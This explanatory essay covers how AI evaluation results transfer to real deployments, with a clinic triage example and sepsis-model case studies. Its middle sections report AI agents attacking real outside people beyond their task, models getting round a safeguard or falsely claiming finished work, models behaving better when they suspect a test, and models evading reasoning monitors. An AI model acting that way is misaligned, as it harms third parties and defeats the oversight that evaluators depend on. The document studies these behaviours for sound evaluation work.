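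The December result is much stronger. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a success rate above roughly 76% under the same conditions. AISI concludes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models could compromise a more secure network without human help, using routes that its designers had not planted. It also reports rapid progress since April. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it states that the results do not reflect performance with them on, as they are in the public product. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

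An attacker could easily afford $168, so the finding doesn't depend on an unrealistic budget. The extra starting access is a better reason for caution. It made the task easier than the designers intended, and only new runs from the intended position would show how much easier. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time, the access alone cannot explain the newer models' success. It also matters why some of GPT-6 Astra's runs didn't finish. Leaving them out would inflate the success rate if the model tended to get stuck in them, but not if the equipment broke down.

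AISI judges that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. According to OpenAI, one way a model can reach that threshold is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits most of this description, but it is a single network and nobody was monitoring it, so the result is better evidence about hardened targets than about defended ones.

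### Which conditions a result carries over to

Success and failure carry over in different directions. Let s(b, d) be the chance that a system succeeds with budget b against opposition d, and assume that a larger budget never hurts and more opposition never helps. Then

s(b′, d′) ≥ s(b, d) whenever b′ ≥ b and d′ ≤ d

A success rate measured under one set of conditions is therefore a minimum for easier conditions and a maximum for harder ones. But real use is often easier in one respect and harder in another. A determined attacker may spend far more than AISI did but will also face defenders, which AISI left out, so AISI's measured rate is not a known minimum or maximum for that attacker. The assumption that easier conditions never lower the success rate can also fail, for instance if an extra tool distracts a model.

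Success under favourable conditions shows that a capability exists, but not that it would work against a defended target, and failure on a small budget doesn't show inability. Testers who want to support a claim of danger should make the test hard, while those who want to support a worst-case claim that a model is safe should make it easy and see whether the model still fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's test on Zero Energy was roughly of this second kind, and its failures there are much more informative than failures behind a strict filter would have been.

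Even a failure under generous conditions needs careful interpretation. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems. The later checkpoint solved Cooling Tower three times, which supports AISI's caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI then found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every run that finished. These findings don't contradict each other, because the targets were different and "hardened" covers a wide range. But AISI's result shows that it would be wrong to shorten Irregular's finding to "GPT-6 Astra cannot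 attack hardened systems."

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, tests for systemic risks should match the model's expected use, with equivalent tools and surrounding software. Developers should infer that use from their planned products and from how customers already use similar models. The tests should also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. Matching both can take separate tests. A hospital's configuration has few tools and strict permissions, while a criminal would use whatever works, so a developer who tested only the hospital's version would learn little about the version a criminal would use.

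### Errors of abstraction

Even a careful comparison is little use if someone is comparing the wrong thing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use *abstraction error* to mean a wrong conclusion reached by treating a partial or simplified object as enough to judge the whole. They focus mainly on audits of AI companies, but customers can make the same errors.

One mistake is to judge a system by testing a different one. A developer may run a large, slow model and a small, cheap one at the same time, along with variants that use more or less computation per answer and versions with different guardrails for particular customers. People easily treat a test of one of these as a test of "the model". The clinics could see a demonstration of the expensive model and then receive a product built on the cheap one. This can happen without anyone lying, since the sales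 team may not know which model the engineers chose.

Another mistake is to judge the present system by results from an old configuration. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift* and warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when one of those assumptions fails. Drift may already have begun before the clinics sign anything, so they should ask when the developer ran the test and what has changed since.

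They can also check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the second, auditors use statistical signatures of each model to help confirm that the models they examined are the ones in use. A clinic could run a cruder check by sending a fixed set of messages to both the tested system and the live one and comparing the answers. Because answers vary between runs, it would have to send each message several times and compare how often each system gives a particular answer. A large difference would reveal a mismatch, but similar rates would not prove that the systems are identical.

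The third error is to infer that the whole system is safe because each part is. Suppose the assistant passes uncertain cases to the staff, as it should, and the patient receives an automatic acknowledgement. The clinics' messaging software, also working as designed, removes messages from the staff's list once they have received a reply. Because the acknowledgement counts as a reply, the uncertain cases disappear from the list. Testing the assistant and the messaging software separately would not reveal this. Someone has to send such a message as a patient and check whether a nurse receives it.

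Brundage and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole companies, where risk arises from how digital systems, hardware and the people who govern them interact. Their remedy requires access to confidential records and, at higher levels, years of continuous checking. For most customers, an end-to-end test of the assembled system is more realistic and would probably catch many of the errors that matter to them.

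### When a system behaves differently under test

Even with an exact copy of the deployed system, the result may mislead if the model recognises the test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and it matters when it changes the model's behaviour. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, the rate of bad behaviour that testers record is

r(test) = a × r(aware) + (1 − a) × r(unaware)

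Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 1% of the time when it does. If it recognises half of its tests, testers will record a rate of 5.5%. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 90% of its tests, they will record 1.9%. The successor appears to misbehave about a third as often, but in ordinary use, where neither model often suspects a test, both misbehave nearly 10% of the time.

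An incident at AISI gave researchers a rare chance to study this problem. In July 2026 the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times, across seven models and two ranges, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test, including the maintainer of an open-source software project. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

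The rate of nine in 43, about 21%, is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use, partly because the public does not get the models in this configuration. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. AISI claims only that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, and declines to estimate how likely it is elsewhere. The agents targeted real people, who were exposed to the system as they would be in a deployment. AISI no longer gives models open internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

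In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident at AISI without an internet connection. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before a key action and made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model resume for up to 50 turns, with a second model inventing the tool responses. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the same situation.

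After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits it still continued in every sample, where "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently continued in situations where, when asked, they said doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and conduct depended partly on the wording of the question, and it almost disappeared for some models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, asking a model for its judgement is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

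The team then ran a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, each beginning after several failed attempts at a cyber challenge. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside party in 60% of samples. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. It was zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

These low rates mean different things for different models. In 153 of its 200 samples, Opus 4.8 still had turns left when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a longer test might well have recorded more attacks. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might have continued if there had been fewer of them. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

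### Two kinds of suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues separate evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its own conduct is under examination, from *simulation awareness*, its recognition that its surroundings are artificial. A model that believes its target is fake may do things it wouldn't do to a real one, which would make the test overstate the danger. Evaluation awareness can have the opposite effect, because the model may behave better than usual.

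The researchers measured both kinds mainly by reading the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. The results were fabricated, which makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions. The researchers also asked the models afterwards what they thought the test was for. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of its written reasoning, but identified one in 45% of its answers.

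Neither figure is a good measure of awareness during the task. Reading the reasoning will miss whatever a model doesn't write down, and asking the model may suggest the idea to it. Replays like these give better evidence of cause and effect, because they change what a model has reason to believe and check whether its behavior changes. But they are slower, and they work only if the model accepts the changed scene as real, which is why the team left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays.

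Test awareness is a serious alternative explanation for the good results of Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the decline to better alignment. Sorting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test would help a little, but not enough, because a model can suspect a test without saying so, and the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways.

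OpenAI's models present a similar difficulty. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra expressed much more awareness of being evaluated in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it relies less on written reasoning. The true difference may therefore be larger than the measured one. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's own account of its tests, again reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to quotations published by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

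AISI's researchers advise against discounting a model's misbehaviour because it believed it was in a simulation. The July incident gives them a strong reason, since Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated and acted against them. It defended this belief with bad arguments, such as treating a file for AI coding assistants as proof that the maintainer was a bot. Testers can also cause the confusion. In four separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A deployed agent may therefore also believe that nothing is real, so a test that reveals how it acts on that belief is useful.

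Bad behaviour in a test should usually count for more than good behaviour. Models sometimes mistake real use for a simulation, so if a model attacks someone while suspecting a simulation, we learn something about what it will do when it makes that mistake. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test may show only that it can recognise one. But the attack rate in a simulation is still not an estimate of the rate in use, and testers who quote it as one would make the mistake that the replays were meant to avoid.

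### Tests built from real usage

If models recognise invented scenarios, testers can try using real ones. They take recorded tasks that people gave an earlier system and have the new model carry them out in a reconstruction of the original environment, so that its mistakes affect nobody. Such a test also includes the vague requests, old files and half-finished work that test authors tend to leave out.

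OpenAI did this on a large scale with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of the system card by the consultancy Futurum Group, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get round a safeguard called Auto-Review, while Sol's rate was 5%, and it was much less likely than Sol to pretend that it had finished work.

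Testers can check any such replay by comparing how often the model voices suspicion in it with how often models do so in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a 0.76% rate of simulation awareness that OpenAI reported for its internal deployment traffic. If a model voices suspicion about as rarely in a replay as in live use, testers have some reason to trust the replay. If it does so in most runs, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's scenarios, it has noticed a difference that the testers should try to find. This check depends on the model writing its suspicions down.

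Removing every clue is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and tried to hide where it was, the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the operators was. In a replay, the tools are the hardest part to imitate. A stored task contains only the responses to the old model's actions, so as soon as the new model does something different, the tester has to invent a response or rebuild the original system, and a capable model may notice inconsistencies.

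Real records also limit what a replay can cover. OpenAI's tasks came from its own use of a coding agent, so the results may not apply well to a nurse's inbox, and they can't cover uses that nobody has tried yet. Ordinary work rarely creates occasions for the most serious misconduct. Few of those 54,000 tasks are likely to have combined a hard problem, repeated failures and an open route to outsiders, the conditions Mythos 5 faced in July. Testers still need invented scenarios for such situations, even though models more easily recognise those scenarios as tests.

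The number of flags also depends on the monitor. Half as many flags could mean half as much misconduct, or that the monitor caught less of it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. If a new model is better than the old one at making misconduct sound acceptable, it will get fewer flags even if both behave equally badly. People could read a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how much the monitor misses.

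A replay is easier and more convincing for the clinics than for a coding agent. They could run last month's 30,000 messages through the exact model version, prompts and filters they plan to use, hold back the replies, and have nurses label a sample. The model would receive each message as it would in normal use, with little to reveal a test. The clinics would need to protect patients' privacy, and could not learn how patients would have answered the assistant's replies. About 600 of the messages would be urgent, fewer than the 1,000 in the developer's test, but they would come from the clinics' own patients, in the proportions the clinics actually receive.

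## Recalculating a result for the cases the deployment will meet

Until the clinics have replayed their own messages, they can get a first estimate by recalculating the developer's result for the mix of messages they receive.

The method is a weighted average. Someone sorts the cases into types, takes the system's score on each type from the test, and weights that score by the type's share of the cases in use:

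expected performance in use = Σ qₖ × aₖ

Here aₖ is the score on type k and qₖ is the share of cases in use that are type k. The test's headline score is the same sum with type k's share of the test cases in place of qₖ.

The estimate is correct if the system performs as well on each type of case in use as it did in the test, and if the test includes every type that occurs in use. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes both assumptions in its definition of a deployment-weighted score. If the test has no cases of some type, that type has no aₖ. Leaving it out and rescaling the other shares amounts to guessing that the system handles it about as well as the rest.

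The shares need to be estimated as carefully as the scores. People who grade a live system's work often see only the cases that drew a complaint or a flag. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that such cases are usually not a probability sample, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Clinics that estimated their mix of messages from complaints would mostly learn who complains, and collecting more complaints would make the estimate look more precise without reducing its bias. They would do better to draw a few hundred messages at random from the whole inbox.

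*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why equal weights may make a system look better than it is. If a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so a person at a random point on it is on a span that averages 6.8 metres. In the same way, users' tasks will fall more often into the wide gaps in a model's knowledge than into the narrow ones, so a benchmark that counts each gap once will understate the errors users meet. This result comes from an economic model rather than from measurement, and the effect could reverse if users learn where the gaps are and avoid them.

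### Rare cases change what a flag means

The clinics should first correct for the share of messages that are urgent. In the developer's test, the assistant flagged 950 of the 1,000 urgent messages and 100 of the 1,000 routine ones, so 950 of its 1,050 flags, or 90.5%, were right. The clinics receive 1,000 messages a day, of which 20 are urgent. At the same rates, the assistant will flag 19 of the 20 urgent messages and 98 of the 980 routine ones, so 19 of its 117 flags, or 16.2%, will be right.

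The assistant is the same, but the *base rate*, the share of cases in a setting that have the property someone is looking for, fell from 50% to 2%. Routine messages are now so much more common than urgent ones that a tenth of the routine messages is a larger number than nearly all of the urgent ones.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. Write U for an urgent message, R for a routine one and F for a flag. The share of all messages that are both urgent and flagged equals P(F|U) × P(U), but it also equals P(U|F) × P(F). Setting these equal and dividing by P(F) gives

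P(U|F) = P(F|U) P(U) / [P(F|U) P(U) + P(F|R) P(R)]

= (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.019 / 0.117 = 16.2%

The denominator is the weighted average from above, with urgent and routine as the two types and the flag rate as the score.

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a message is urgent by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. In the test, the odds started at 1 to 1 and rose to 9.5 to 1. At the clinics, they start at 1 to 49 and rise to 9.5 to 49. For half the flags to be right, the multiplier would have to be 49. To reach that while still catching 95% of urgent messages, the assistant would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to just under 2%. The clinics could discuss that figure with the developer.

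Overall accuracy barely reflects this, falling only from 92.5% to 90.1%. A program that marked every message routine would score 98%.

It may be acceptable for only 16.2% of flags to be correct. Staff who read only the flagged messages would read 117 a day instead of 1,000 and would still see 19 of the 20 urgent ones, though a test with staff would be needed to show whether they would keep reading carefully. The 16.2% also depends on the estimate that 2% of messages are urgent. If that estimate came from a nurse who read 500 random messages and found 10 urgent ones, the true share of urgent messages could plausibly be between 1.1% and 3.6%, and the share of correct flags between about 10% and 26%.

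### A correction for language

The 95% is itself an average. Suppose that 880 of the developer's urgent messages were in English and 120 were in other languages, and that the assistant caught 854 of the first group (97%) and 96 of the second (80%). With the test's shares,

0.88 × 97% + 0.12 × 80% = 95%

If only 60% of the clinics' urgent messages are in English,

0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 80% = 90.2%

A drop of five points looks small, but it means that the assistant will miss about two urgent messages a day instead of one.

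The new figure is also less certain, because 120 messages now account for 40% of the weight. Its margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the original. That makes it roughly as precise as a fresh test on 390 urgent messages from the clinics. A developer who expected customers with many languages could have avoided this loss of precision by including more messages in those languages.

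Choosing the types involves a similar trade-off. The first assumption is more believable for "urgent messages in Polish about children" than for "urgent messages", but a test of ordinary size will have only a handful of cases of the narrower type. The clinics should also choose the types before they see the scores, for the same reason they should fix the claim and the setting first.

### Deciding which number to estimate

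Recalculating a result requires choosing which quantity to estimate, because a single accuracy figure can stand for several. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the potential questions similar to those.

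Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have almost the same value but different uncertainty. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so enough repeat runs will measure it precisely. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark could have contained other questions, and repeat runs can't remove that uncertainty. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they differ on similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says this happened with some pairs among the 22 models tested.

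Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It often gives narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between repeated attempts at a question from variation between questions, which an average combines. A set of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their results varied less between repeated attempts but more between questions.

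The clinics need a third quantity, accuracy on the messages they will receive, because the first two accuracies don't measure it. If half the messages in a benchmark are urgent, generalized accuracy is the accuracy on "similar" messages that are also half urgent, a mix no clinic receives.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, offer a way to define such a quantity. They borrow the idea of an *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, from international guidelines for clinical trials. An evaluator specifies the population, how the data will be collected and labelled, the measure for each case, and how to combine the cases into one figure. For the clinics, the estimand might be the share of urgent patient messages over the next three months that the assistant flags. Two nurses would judge urgency without seeing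 the assistant's answer, and every urgent message would count equally.

Leaving the population vague can reverse a ranking. Binette and Reiter compare two small language models on a benchmark of formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. The weighted average then gives:

| Share of easy questions | Llama 2 7b | Mistral 7b |
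|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.6% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 46.4% | 52.0% |

The models' ranking reverses when about 53% of the questions are easy. Both models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair in which each model is better at something. A buyer who doesn't know how difficult their own work is can't tell from the overall scores which model to choose.

Base rates can also reverse rankings. In another of Binette and Reiter's examples, two systems group 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. In simulated tests on 10 people at a time, the worse system scored higher 66% of the time. They attribute this to the share of photograph pairs that show the same person. The small tests had one matching pair for every 10 non-matching pairs, but the full collection had only one for every 43, so the small tests gave too little weight to false matches.

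### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients, covering 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

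The researchers measured Epic's sepsis model mainly by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the alerts were correct.

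A low base rate helps explain the 12%, but it can't by itself explain the 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the low AUROC to the labels Epic used to develop the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels can score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores made after a clinician had acted.

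Epic replied that a higher alarm threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it did miss. Moving the threshold also does not change the AUROC.

Later studies mostly support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for the first version of the model from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC at individual sites ranged from 0.54, at a hospital where 12% of patients had sepsis, to 0.72, at one where 4% did. But some vendor results do hold at other sites. Epic's separate model for predicting patient deterioration scored 0.79 in outside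 studies, compared with the 0.80 that Epic's own figures imply.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It performed better than the first version at every site, and its AUROC was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

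| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These figures allow a check on the clinics' method. If Michigan had taken MetroHealth's rates (60% of cases caught, 4% false alarms) and corrected them for its own base rate with Bayes' rule, it would have expected about 39% of alerts to be right. The true figure was 13%, so MetroHealth's uncorrected 20% would have been a better guess.

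The error came from the first assumption, that the false-alarm rate would carry over, and not from Bayes' rule. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital and does worse in specialist centres with complicated patients. The typical patient also received 93 scores at Michigan, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, so the model probably had more chances to raise a false alarm at Michigan. A hospital that sorted its patients by length of stay and place of onset before recalculating might have got a much more accurate result.

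### Missing cases and misleading labels

Recalculating can't supply evidence about cases that the test left out. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the second version's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there. A hospital that wants to know how many septic patients the alarm will help needs the 42% figure.

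A few missing cases can matter a lot if the errors on them are large. Binette and Reiter trained two models to predict California house prices from random samples of 2,000 districts, then used a standard method, cross-validation, to estimate each model's error from the same sample. The simpler model's typical error was about $200,000, compared with $74,000 for the other, yet cross-validation gave the simpler model the lower estimated error 75% of the time. Most samples lacked a few very unusual districts, and the simpler model predicted prices of minus several million dollars for some of them. For the clinics, the equivalent might be a message containing only a photograph. They can look for such gaps without running the assistant, by reading their own messages and listing the kinds that the test lacks.

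Labels can fail to carry over even when the patients do. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in and around Boston, without showing clinicians the scores. They then applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same encounters:

| Definition and its main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
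|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, for reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3, for clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients, the hospitals and the scores were identical, so the definition explains the whole difference. No set of weights could convert one of these results into another, because the same patient can count as a success under one definition and a failure under another. The clinics would have the same problem if the developer's definition of "urgent" differed from theirs.

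The way people produce labels also matters. Binette and Reiter describe an evaluation of a system that works out which patents belong to the same inventor. The people preparing the correct answers started from the system's own predictions and fixed what looked wrong, so the result measured how far the system fell short of a lightly corrected version of itself. Binette and Reiter think this was still useful for improving the system, as long as the report states that this is what the evaluation measured. Labels from nurses who see the assistant's mark before deciding whether a message is urgent would have the same bias.

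### When the types are stand-ins for something else

The recalculation for language assumed that language makes the assistant miss messages, but another explanation fits the developer's figures equally well. Suppose the assistant catches 98% of urgent messages about a single symptom and 78% of those that describe several, whatever the language. Suppose also that 5% of the English messages in the test described several symptoms, compared with 90% of those in other languages, because the developer got the latter from a service for elderly patients. The assistant would then catch 97% of the English messages and 80% of the others, as before.

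Now suppose that, in every language, only 5% of the clinics' urgent messages describe several symptoms. The assistant will then catch 97% of all urgent messages, so the recalculated 90.2% is less accurate than the 95% it replaced.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out a theory of when such recalculations are justified. They call a causal finding *transportable* if researchers can work out what it would be in a new population from the original experiment and observations of that population. In their example, researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can again use a weighted average, weighting the effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

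Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. The two are correlated, but of the two, only age changes the effect of the treatment. If language skills differ between the cities because New Yorkers acquire them younger, while ages are the same, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skills would make it wrong. If language skills differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so no statistical test on them will distinguish the two.

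Their remedy is to draw the assumptions in a *selection diagram*, where arrows run from causes to effects and a square marks each mechanism that may differ between the two populations. The researchers assume that any mechanism without a square is the same in both. A mathematical procedure then determines whether the finding is transportable and, if so, which formula to use. The formula may not be the simple weighted average. The diagram also makes the assumptions public. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to list threats to their conclusions publicly but keep their assumptions private, because stating an assumption invites criticism.

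People seldom know why a language model makes a particular mistake, so they have little basis for drawing the arrows. But they can experiment on a model more easily than on patients. The developer could translate the 24 missed messages into English and run them again. If the assistant still missed nearly all of them, language would be an unlikely explanation. The developer could also translate English messages that the assistant caught and count how many it then missed.

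Causes can differ even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables it examined were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% were in intensive care. Some of that drop may be due to smaller numbers of patients. Simple scores with fixed rules became less accurate in departments where their variables were less informative, but machine-learning models kept more of their accuracy. A difference between sites therefore doesn't always invalidate a result.

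Deploying a system can also change the mix of cases it receives. If quick replies encouraged patients to send another 1,000 routine messages a day, the assistant would raise 198 false alarms instead of 98, and only 8.8% of its flags would be right. The formula therefore needs the shares that will hold once the assistant is running, which may differ from those in last month's inbox.

### What general scores can predict

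Some people would consider most of this unnecessary because they think AI models differ mainly in general ability. On that view, a model that does well on many benchmarks will probably do well on a new task, whatever the exact mix of cases.

If one model is better than another on every type of case, changing the weights given to those types cannot reverse their order. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) recalculates scores on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, with equal weight for each subject, with weight in proportion to the number of questions, and with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The leading model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6% respectively, and stayed about 10 points ahead of the runner-up each time. But doubling some weights is a mild change and 10 points is a large lead, so this result doesn't show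 that the order would hold under larger changes or between closely matched models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, takes the idea further by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates one ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. A single scale is useful only because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together across models. That correlation is between benchmarks, so it doesn't establish that a model's position on the scale predicts how well it will handle a clinic's inbox.

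Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, are more sceptical of averages. They note that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition is almost no help in predicting whether it will solve a particular problem, and that such averages extrapolate poorly even to other mathematics benchmarks. They propose rating every question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and how unusual the question is, and using a model's answers to estimate the level it can reach on each. If a question demands level 4 on some scale and the model reaches only level 2, they predict that it will fail and can point to that gap as the reason.

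Zhou and colleagues applied this method to 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Predictions based on the ratings were better than those from standard machine-learning methods, especially for tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. This is promising for cases missing from the test, because someone could rate a new kind of message and estimate how likely the assistant is to handle it well before testing any. But the method relies on detailed information about each case, which supports the argument for looking at the mix of cases. It also predicts answers to benchmark questions, and Zhou and colleagues present it as groundwork for more realistic testing.

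Patterns among existing models may also not hold for better ones. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation* cites a 2025 comparison of methods that use earlier models' results to estimate a new model's full benchmark score from a few selected questions. When the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones, none of the methods consistently beat the average score on a random subset of questions.

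General scores are enough to support some claims, such as that a much stronger model will probably be better at ordinary work with text, or that the field has advanced over a year. A company choosing a tool to suggest titles for meeting notes could reasonably rely on them, since a poor choice would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The clinics could use them to cut ten candidate models to two.

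General scores are not enough when the claim is about a rate in a particular setting, or when the models are close. These scores don't include the clinics' base rate, so the clinics can't learn from them that five flags in six will be false alarms. A higher score also doesn't show how the assistant handles urgent messages in Polish. To choose between the last two models, the clinics should label a random sample of their own messages, add extra urgent ones because the sample will contain few, and weight the results to match the true mix of messages.

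## Testing with the people who will use the system

However carefully the clinics weight a score, it describes the assistant working alone. What patients get from it also depends on the patients. They may leave out the symptom that matters, misread the reply, trust it too much or ignore it. Some already know what to do, so even perfect advice changes nothing for them. To find out whether a system helps, testers need two measurements of people:

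benefit = result people get with the system − result they get without it

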